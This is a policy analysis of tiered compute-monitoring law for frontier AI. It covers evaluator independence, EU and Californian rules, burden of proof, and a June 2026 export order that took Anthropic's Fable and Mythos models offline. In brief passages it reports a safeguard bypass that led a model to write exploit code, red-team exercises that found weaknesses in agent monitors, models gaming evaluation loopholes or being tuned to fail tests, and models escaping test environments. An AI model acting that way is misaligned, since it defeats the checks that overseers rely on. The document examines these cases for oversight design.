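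Compute customers also differ from phone users because most large ones are companies. The Directive protects the "legitimate interests" of corporate subscribers, but it defines a user as a natural person, and the Court's worry about detailed profiles concerns private lives. A record of a company's chip use may expose its trade secrets but not anyone's religion or health. A court might therefore accept more monitoring of compute than of phones on the same evidence. It would have less reason to if the records covered individuals, such as a researcher renting chips under their own name.

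The hardest difference to reconcile with the case law is that the danger comes from a technology rather than from particular people. Targeted retention assumes some link between particular people and a threat, but a capability finding is about a model, and everyone able to run that model has the same link to the threat. The finding also shows only that someone could cause harm, not that anyone intends to. Once developers have released a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall the copies, so the danger may never end. That looks like the general and permanent risk that the Court refused to treat as a threat to national security.

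The safer reading of the case law is that an evaluation alone could support targeted measures, but monitoring every customer would need more concrete evidence, such as intelligence that a group was trying to use the model to build a weapon. A government could argue, however, that the threat only has to be foreseeable.

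## Deciding who certifies that a trigger has been met

Moving users to a different tier involves three jobs. Someone has to establish the fact, for example that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon. Someone has to order the measure, such as moving everyone who runs that model at large scale to Tier 3. And someone has to review the order when a company or customer objects.

Proposals often give these jobs to one body. Under a voluntary safety policy, the developer does all of them. On one account of Becker's bill in California, the emergency services office would both find that AI was advancing dangerously fast and impose the limits. By contrast, Trump's June 2026 order has the NSA's director decide which models count as covered, but gives officials little guidance on what to do if testing reveals a threat. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs a congressional AI caucus, criticized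 this lack of guidance when the order came out, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

If the same regulator decides whether a trigger has been met and what to do about it, its preferred response can influence its finding, just as the prospect of a pause put pressure on Anthropic's judgements about its own models. Giving the first job to separate evaluators reduces that risk but leaves open how far their findings should bind the regulator. If every finding changes the tier automatically, the evaluators are in effect setting policy, and those with a stake in it will lobby them. If the regulator can ignore findings, the trigger has little effect. A workable compromise would make changes automatic in the lower tiers and, in the higher tiers, give the regulator a fixed number of days to raise the tier or publish its reasons for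 refusing.

### Six candidates for finding the fact

The ratings below are rough, and several depend on details that a law would have to settle, such as who pays.

| Candidate | Access | Independence | Skill | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | None | Highest for its own models | Fastest | To the state only if false reports carry penalties |
| An evaluator the developer hires | What the developer agrees to share | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | High at a few organisations | Weeks for tests, months for a full review | Contract and reputation |
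| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | Depends on who pays them and how long they stay | High, and grows with knowledge of the company | Fast | To whoever receives their reports |
| A government institute | By agreement, or by law if it has the power | From companies, but not from ministers | Good, with access to classified knowledge | Depends on staffing | To ministers and the legislature |
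| An expert panel | Limited | High if members have no ties to developers | Broad, but part-time | Slow | Through published reasons |
| A court or independent authority | What the parties bring | Highest | Low on technical questions | Slow, except in emergencies | Through appeals and published rulings |

Developers know their models best, but a company under monitoring should not make the final decision on whether monitoring begins. Amodei conceded part of this in September when he wrote that Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats that sentence as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic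 is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The US government has leaned toward self-regulation. At the end of September, technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

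METR's work shows what an outside evaluator can do when companies cooperate. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR says no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. That is reassuring about this report, but a regulator could not rely on the arrangement if a company refused to cooperate next time.

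Full reviews are also slow. METR has evaluated several models before release, but it published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. If certification had to wait for such a review, the trigger would take effect about two or three months late.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give an outside team ongoing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models, so it could notice a dangerous capability before release. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators.

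Shorter visits have already exposed vulnerabilities. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new ones. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research, uncovered others.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Banking also shows that access is not enough. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may also come to see its risks as its staff do, or hope to work there. Rotating them between companies would help, but they would know each one less well.

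Government institutes have public authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its staff may receive versions with safeguards weakened or removed, JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reported. This matters for a capability trigger because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to. But CAISI is independent only of the companies, not of the administration. The government renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. CAISI's access also depends on these agreements, and Britain's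 AI Security Institute has likewise tested models by agreement with developers, so a company could withdraw access just when a finding seemed likely.

In June, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. CAISI would also work with the firms it evaluates to develop the test methods that are still missing. Khan notes that, with only about five frontier labs to assess, the government could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

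According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. These tests are easy to repeat across models, but NIST, the US standards agency, warns that capable models may exploit loopholes in the tasks. A model could then pass without having the skill being tested, and an inexperienced certifier might raise the tier by mistake.

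### Alerts and evaluations under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act partly separates the jobs. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for being classified as a systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and reasons behind the suspicion.

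After an alert, the Commission may request documents and, under Article 92, evaluate the model itself, but it is not obliged to act. It can evaluate the model if the documents leave doubts about whether the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to run the tests. It can also demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code, and a company that refuses risks a fine.

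Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the EU's courts can review its actions. The outside experts can raise a suspicion, but the Commission decides whether it is correct and issues any order. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, and no qualified alert or Article 92 evaluation appears to have been made public.

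A tiered monitoring law could adopt the expert-panel alerts in Article 90 of the EU AI Act. A part-time panel cannot run a laboratory trial every time a company releases a model, but it can draw attention to a capability that neither the developer nor the regulator wants to find. The law could improve on Article 90 by requiring the regulator to respond publicly to each alert by a deadline.

### California's "trust but verify"

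California's SB 53 relies much more on developers. Its approach comes from the "trust but verify" ethos recommended in a report by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The law is supposed to produce evidence for later rules, because legislating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave the public exposed.

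California's law is weaker on verification. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the emergency services office but does not give a state agency the power to test models itself. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

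If a monitoring regime relied on SB 53 for its triggers, developers would certify their own models. A developer could be penalized for a false report, but only if someone discovered it was false. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state disclosure laws like this one but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

In 2026 California's legislators passed a bill by McNerney that gives independent organisations a role in verifying safety claims under a voluntary scheme, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. In December, lawmakers introduced the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials stop a training run in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). The bill would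 also extend the state's AI rules to more companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). If officials needed a finding from the auditors before they could stop a run, different people would make the finding and order the stop. Otherwise the auditors would do little more than supply information.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

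A company that chooses its own evaluator can get a lenient result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a capability that the model has. With a single assigned evaluator, the company has a 30% chance of a false all-clear. If it can try three and publish only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³), assuming the evaluators' errors are independent.

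Anthropic's proposed *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, and a common industry fund or the government could pay them. They would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review saying whether they disagreed with the report's conclusions. The developer could protect confidential information but could not otherwise stop them from publishing their concerns.

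Amodei's November principles are less specific. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that he would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Licensing keeps out unqualified evaluators but does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licence holder.

Random assignment works well only if there are enough good evaluators, and Anthropic accepts that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. People with the necessary skills also change employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined California's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Anthropic suggests a cooling-off period after an evaluator leaves a job, which would reduce conflicts of interest but also reduce the number of available evaluators.

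Funding is probably easier to fix. METR, a donation-funded nonprofit, secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so a large evaluator does not have to depend on fees from the companies it assesses. Security is harder, because each new organisation with access to unreleased models gives thieves another target. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

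### When evaluators disagree

If two competent evaluators test the same model and report opposite results, the result that shows a dangerous capability deserves more weight. The evaluator who didn't find the capability may not have tried hard enough. The developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, a concern METR (2024) raised.

A model's success on a test can also be misleading if it exploited a loophole, so the evaluators should exchange their records before anyone votes, and whoever doubts the result should try to reproduce it. A common reporting format would show whether they disagree about the test, the effort put into it or the pass mark. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly argues for transparent, comparable methods, especially when independent third parties develop the tests.

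If they still disagree, the law needs a voting rule. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a real capability and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there, and their errors are again independent.

| Rule | Chance of missing a real capability | Chance of a false trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One positive finding is enough | 3% | 14% |
| Two of the three must agree | 22% | 0.7% |

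Evaluators use many of the same methods and would often make the same mistakes, so neither rule would work as well as these figures suggest. Accepting a single positive finding suits Tier 2, where a false trigger requires one developer to disclose how it divides its compute. Requiring two positive findings out of three is more reasonable for Tier 3, which covers customers who had no part in building the model.

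### Secret evidence and political quarrels

A certifier can have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a test for biological weapons skills might help someone make a weapon, and developers could train their models to pass or fail it. But secrecy makes a finding hard to challenge. The White House would not say who had seen its unpublished evaluation framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. A cloud customer moved to Tier 3 because of a finding would have even less information with which to challenge it.

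Often the certifier could disclose the capability it found and a record of what the model did, while keeping the rest of the test secret. The developer could then try to reproduce the result on its own model. If even this disclosure would reveal too much, a judge could examine the evidence in private. In its 2013 *Kadi* judgment, about a man whose assets the EU had frozen on suspicion of links to terrorism, the European Court of Justice held that courts must look for ways to reconcile secrecy with a fair hearing, such as giving the person a summary of the evidence. These arrangements would have to exist before the first trigger, but Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for using classified knowledge in model evaluations do not currently exist in usable form.

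A government could also use a finding to punish a company it has a political quarrel with. Anthropic proposed several safeguards against such abuse in the same month that the government used an export control order to shut down the company's models. Under its proposal, the agency could act only on specified violations, such as missing reports, an unqualified evaluator, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions quickly in court. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court to impose any remedy except temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe.

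These safeguards would protect a company well against a hostile government. But they would also prevent the government from acting if its own experts saw a danger that every approved evaluator had missed. The company proposing them would benefit from that restraint. The rule could be looser for monitoring orders, which do less damage than a shutdown. A government institute's finding might be enough for Tier 2, with confirmation from an evaluator outside the government required for Tiers 3 and 4.

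Favouritism towards a company is harder to challenge than bias against it, because a company that escapes monitoring has no reason to complain. The institute could publish its results for all models of similar capability, so that outsiders could see whether it had spared one. The expert panel's alerts would provide another check, as long as ministers could not dismiss its members.

### The burden of proof at each tier

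Evaluators will often be unsure, and the burden of proof determines what happens then. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, L the harm that extra monitoring would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the monitoring if it doesn't. Raising the tier is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

If the preventable harm, L, equals the cost, the regulator should act only when the capability is more likely than not to exist. If L is 99 times the cost, a 1% probability is enough. L includes only the harm that monitoring would prevent, so it may be small even for a terrible weapon if a novice can make it with very little compute.

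Tier 0 needs no finding, because the legislature justifies the basic records once, when it passes the law. Tier 1 needs only the general evidence about the scale of compute that European case law would probably require.

In Tier 2, the developer can bear the burden of showing that its model is well short of the threshold, as Anthropic's own policy already calls for. The developer has the model, knows it better than anyone and is the only company that has to disclose more if it fails to show this. Anthropic's framework divides the burden similarly. A developer that does not produce an adequate evaluation commits a violation, but once it does, the agency must find significant risk before it can act against the model.

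In Tier 3, the regulator should have to show that the capability more likely than not exists. A developer's failure to prove its model safe is a poor reason to monitor customers, who did not build the model and usually can't test it properly. For continuous inspection in Tier 4, the European case law already points to a stricter rule that requires grounds for suspicion and prior approval.

A deadline can shift the burden of a slow evaluation without saying so explicitly. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if CAISI ran out of time, so the public would bear the risk of the government's delay. Keeping Tier 2 disclosure in place until the evaluation was finished would put the burden of delay on the developer instead, but it would also give CAISI less reason to hurry.

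People who disagree about the burden of proof often agree about the test results. Someone who expects a missed capability to lead to a pandemic will set L thousands of times higher than C and want developers to prove that their models are safe. Someone who expects governments to misuse the records will count that misuse in C and want the state to prove the danger. Others reject the calculation. Under the European Court of Justice's approach, a state must justify an intrusion by its aim, necessity and safeguards, however large L is.

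## Raising the tier: orders, time limits and review

When an evaluator finds that a model has a dangerous capability, an official still has to turn the finding into an order. A careful official would write down the reasons, choose the least intrusive tier that deals with the danger, decide which models or companies the order covers, give them notice, set an end date, and submit the order to someone who can overturn it. These steps take time, so if users can already exploit the capability, there is a serious argument for issuing the order first and explaining it later.

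The closest real case is the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline. The order restricted access to the models and did not monitor compute, but the government acted on a report of a dangerous capability and relented once it was satisfied. It skipped most of the steps in between, so the case gives some idea of how useful each step is.

### The Anthropic order of June 2026

The executive order of 2 June invited developers to submit new models for voluntary review. The White House gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme, under which officials would also help choose the "trusted partners" who receive a model early. A disclaimer states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, but it covers only that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used some of those powers ten days after the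 order.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. With those prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

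On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The department also threatened criminal charges, according to the PYMNTS headline *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

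Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export licence, which takes effect at once and without public consultation. He cited one power covering items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and another allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against every foreign person. The Commerce Department had also told the cloud industry for years that remote access to software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the letter's legal backing was novel and uncertain.

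The government gave little evidence at the start. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had verbally described only a narrow bypass. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a different account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. He said that a credible partner of both sides demonstrated the bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Both accounts could be true, since a company can refuse a request without having received written evidence.

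More evidence came out at the end, nearly all from Anthropic. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Staff at CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, found them "extraordinarily strong".

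Anthropic also reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. The government does not appear to have published an assessment confirming or contradicting this.

The fix also had little to do with the legal grounds for the order. Lutnick had cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get access, but a classifier that blocks a type of request does not check users' nationality, and foreign users regained access to Fable along with everyone else. On the day he lifted the controls, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

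Few people outside the Commerce Department had a chance to review the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but nobody has to consult them about an "is informed" letter. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but no court appears to have ruled before access returned eight days later.

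### The argument over speed

The government's best argument is that a bypass can spread quickly. Anyone who learns the right prompts can use them immediately, on a model that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people. Public consultation would take months, and publishing the reasons could reveal the technique. Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration's approach, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The pressure also led Anthropic, within three weeks, to build a new safeguard and promise the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards.

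Critics object first to the lack of a standard. Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, companies could hardly release any new models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down a lab's model whenever anyone reports a vulnerability in it.

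Secrecy made this worse. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before then, suggested that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and what Anthropic had to do about it. People had reason to speculate, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk months earlier.

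The Center for American Progress argues that the result is licensing in practice. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path, which suggests that the scheme is not fully voluntary.

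The available evidence supports having an emergency power much more strongly than it supports this use of it. A serious bypass could justify acting within hours, but a few days of checking would probably have shown how serious this one was.

### The finding and the reasons

Under a tiered monitoring law, an order would start with a finding from someone other than the official who signs it. In June, the report came from a company with its own commercial interests, and the government has not made public any checks it made. Rasser proposes a statutory agency that would have 72 hours to check a credible and acute threat before issuing a temporary order.

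Rasser argues that three days would be enough, even though developers test their own models for months, because the agency would check only the specific claim and would already hold results from testing before release. In the Fable case, the obvious check was to give the same task to other public models, and Anthropic was already reporting that comparison on the evening of the order. Speed would still depend on staffing, and Rasser estimates that CAISI has roughly 30 staff.

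California's emergency proposals of November 2026, which no legislature has enacted, are vaguer about the trigger. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited outside systems, but it gives no capability, test or pass mark for either the shutdown power or the cap on recursive self-improvement.

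An open-ended trigger makes some sense for a shutdown, because officials may have to respond to something nobody foresaw. It suits monitoring less well, because the records have to exist before the emergency. The proposed requirement that companies prepare verified shutdown procedures in advance is more useful for a tiered regime. A similar rule could require compute providers to show that they can monitor one customer without monitoring all of them.

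Written reasons could fit on one page covering the capability, the evidence, why a lower tier would not be enough, and what would end the order. Anything that would help an attacker could go in a classified annex. The conditions for ending the order are important, but they are the easiest part to leave out under pressure. Six days after the shutdown, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). With no published criteria, Anthropic had to negotiate to get the requirement lifted.

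### The least intrusive tier

The June order had only two settings, on and off. Rasser would match the remedy to the severity of the problem:

| Problem | Rasser's remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow bypass of safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
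| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and classified review |

An official choosing a compute-monitoring tier would also have to ask what the extra information was for. If a model greatly speeds up the discovery of software flaws, the government needs to know who is running it on a large scale. Tier 1 usage reports would help with that, but inspecting the developer's code would not. Sometimes the best source is something other than compute records. Anthropic was already keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. The government could have asked the company to search those records for the reported technique while engineers fixed the classifier. The search would have intruded on some users' privacy but left the model running for everyone else.

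There is no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is, which slows the choice. Anthropic has proposed a scale with four criteria: how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. The reported Fable technique would score low on added capability if Anthropic's comparisons are right. Officials could use a similar scale to decide how many tiers an order may skip.

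### Who the order covers

The order of 12 June was too narrow and too broad. It covered two models from one company, although models from other companies could apparently do the same thing, and it applied to every foreign person, including researchers at Anthropic who might have been needed to fix the problem. A company-specific order is quick to write, but it does not restrict equally capable rivals and it invites suspicion of a grudge. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish the technical parameters that concern it, in a category reserved for newly controlled technologies. All developers would then know whether the controls applied to them, though the government would first have to work out those parameters.

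An order also has to use distinctions that the company can make. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so a limit on some users led to a shutdown for everyone.

Compute monitoring has a similar problem. Suppose an order moves everyone running a certain model on a large scale to Tier 3. Even with workload classification, a cloud provider cannot tell which model a customer is running. If the model is available only through its developer, the developer's customer list would identify its users. If anyone can download the weights, the provider would have to rely on customers' declarations or classify the work of every large customer. An order aimed at one model would then cover a whole sector, and the official signing it should justify that wider scope.

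### Notice and provisional orders

Anthropic's customers had no warning of the shutdown. According to the think tank CEPA, it also hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. Legion told the court that losing the models was eroding its viability as a business. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a reason not to rely on a single option.

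A monitoring order would not cut off anyone's access, so short notice would do less damage. Long notice could also defeat the order's purpose. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of its rated speed needs about 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. A customer with 30 days' notice could finish the run before monitoring began. In 72 hours, the same cluster would complete only about a tenth of it.

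But monitoring can do harm that a shutdown does not. Anthropic could turn Fable back on, whereas a regulator cannot unread a company's research logs. An emergency order should therefore begin by quickly freezing the provider's records. Customers could then have a few days to object before the regulator sees anything. The provider could keep the freeze confidential for those first days if customers might otherwise move their work elsewhere.

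Provisional orders let a government act on incomplete evidence without making the result permanent. Under Rasser's scheme, the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days, with independent validation, and the order would lapse if the agency missed the deadline. The table adapts this scheme to the upper tiers of the illustrative ladder, with example deadlines.

| Tier | What the regulator needs at the start | Deadline | If nobody meets the deadline |
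|---|---|---|---|
| 2: disclosure | A finding by a government institute | 30 days for the developer to show that its model is well short of the threshold | Disclosure continues until the order's end date |
| 3: classification | One positive finding and written reasons | 30 days for an evaluator outside the government to confirm the finding | Customers go back to Tier 1 |
| 4: continuous inspection | Grounds for suspecting the company | 72 hours to get approval from a court or independent body, in emergencies only | Inspectors leave |

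The defaults follow the burden of proof, which falls on the developer at Tier 2 and on the regulator above it.

Thirty days would be enough to test for some capabilities, such as Astra's cyber skills, but almost never for biological weapons capabilities, which take much longer to test. Most Tier 3 orders based on biological evidence would therefore lapse. That is tolerable when the concern is help given to novices, who use too little compute for monitoring to catch them. It could be a serious gap if a state programme were using a model on a large scale, and a legislature might reasonably allow one extension if testing was under way.

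Regulators and developers could both abuse the 30-day limit. A regulator could reissue the same order each time it expired, so the law should require new evidence for a repeat. A developer could withhold access until the order expired, so the law should pause the limit while the developer does so.

Even a confirmed order needs an end date. Lutnick's letter had none, and when he partly relaxed the controls, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". If orders expired after perhaps three months, the regulator would have to justify each renewal with current evidence. A shorter period would protect customers better but would keep evaluators retesting old models instead of testing new ones.

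### Review without a complaint

Anthropic disputed the order publicly but did not go to court. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may bring faster and more favourable results than litigation. That is sensible advice for a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release, but it means the party who knows most about the evidence may never challenge it in court. Legion, which did sue, had no access to the technical findings.

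Review should therefore not depend on a complaint. The regulator could be required to take every Tier 3 order to a court or independent body when it seeks confirmation at 30 days. The European Court of Justice requires this kind of check for general retention. This would add work for the regulator and the reviewers, and a reviewer who heard only the regulator's side might approve nearly everything. A lawyer with security clearance could argue for the customers, including those who don't yet know about the order.

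The reviewer should be able to narrow an order as well as cancel it. A judge who can only approve or cancel an order may hesitate to cancel it when the danger might be real. In June, it took two weeks of private negotiation for even a short list of organisations to regain access to Mythos. A judge who could narrow the order could have asked in the first few days whether cyber defenders had to lose access at all.

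## Lowering the tier: legal duties, evidence and stored data

Suppose a regulator has moved everyone who runs a certain model at large scale to Tier 3, and six months later a second laboratory fails to reproduce the finding behind the order. Depending on the law, the regulator may have to lower the tier, may be free to choose, or may lack the power to lower it. Lowering the tier does not by itself determine what happens to the records the regulator has already collected. In France, for example, when an order to store everyone's phone and internet records ends, the records can stay in storage for up to another year.

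### When the state has to lower the tier

European case law comes closest to imposing a duty. Under the CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), a government may extend an order for general retention only if the threat that justified it persists. Otherwise the order lapses, so the government has to justify keeping it. On the illustrative ladder, orders under the higher tiers would also lapse unless the regulator renewed them, while the identity checks in Tier 0 could continue indefinitely.

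The Conseil d'État (2023), France's highest administrative court, held that renewing a one-year order does not require a threat of a different kind or intensity from the previous year's, only that a serious threat exists. It rejected a challenge by the phone company Free and two individuals to the order that the prime minister issued in October 2022. The judges did look at the facts, including eight terrorist attacks carried out since 2020 and ten foiled plots. But applied to AI, the same reasoning would let a regulator renew a tier every year because of one old evaluation, as long as people could still use the model.

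The court ruled on 30 June 2023, more than eight months into a twelve-month order. Challengers can ask French judges for an urgent suspension, but those who take the ordinary route may win only a few months of relief.

The Conseil d'État also noted that the government can end an order early if the reasons for it disappear. French administrative law more generally requires the administration to repeal a regulation that a change of facts has made unlawful. People affected can request the repeal and go to court if the administration refuses. A monitoring law could usefully copy this rule so that customers can act on new evidence before an order expires.

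Under the 2020 judgment, a national court that finds a general retention order unlawful may not keep it in force, even temporarily, while the legislature replaces it. A regulator that based all its monitoring on one broad order could therefore lose every tier at once, which is a good reason to issue a separate order for each tier.

American law imposes no general duty on agencies to relax a rule when the evidence for it weakens. A company can petition the agency to change the rule, but in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court called judicial review of a refusal "extremely limited". A duty to lower a tier would have to come from the monitoring statute.

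### When the state may lower it

A regulator may lack the power to lower a tier it considers pointless. If a statute puts a model's users in Tier 3 whenever a named test has a certain result, they stay there until the evaluators withdraw the result or the legislature changes the law. Only the legislature can change the compute threshold in California's SB 53, though a state department reviews the definition of a frontier model every year and recommends changes. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can amend the compute threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object.

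A trigger fixed in statute protects the public from a regulator who gives in to lobbying, but it also prevents a sensible regulator from responding to something the legislature did not foresee, such as a vaccine. One compromise would let the regulator move a model's users down one tier at a time, provided it publishes its reasons and an evaluator outside the government agrees.

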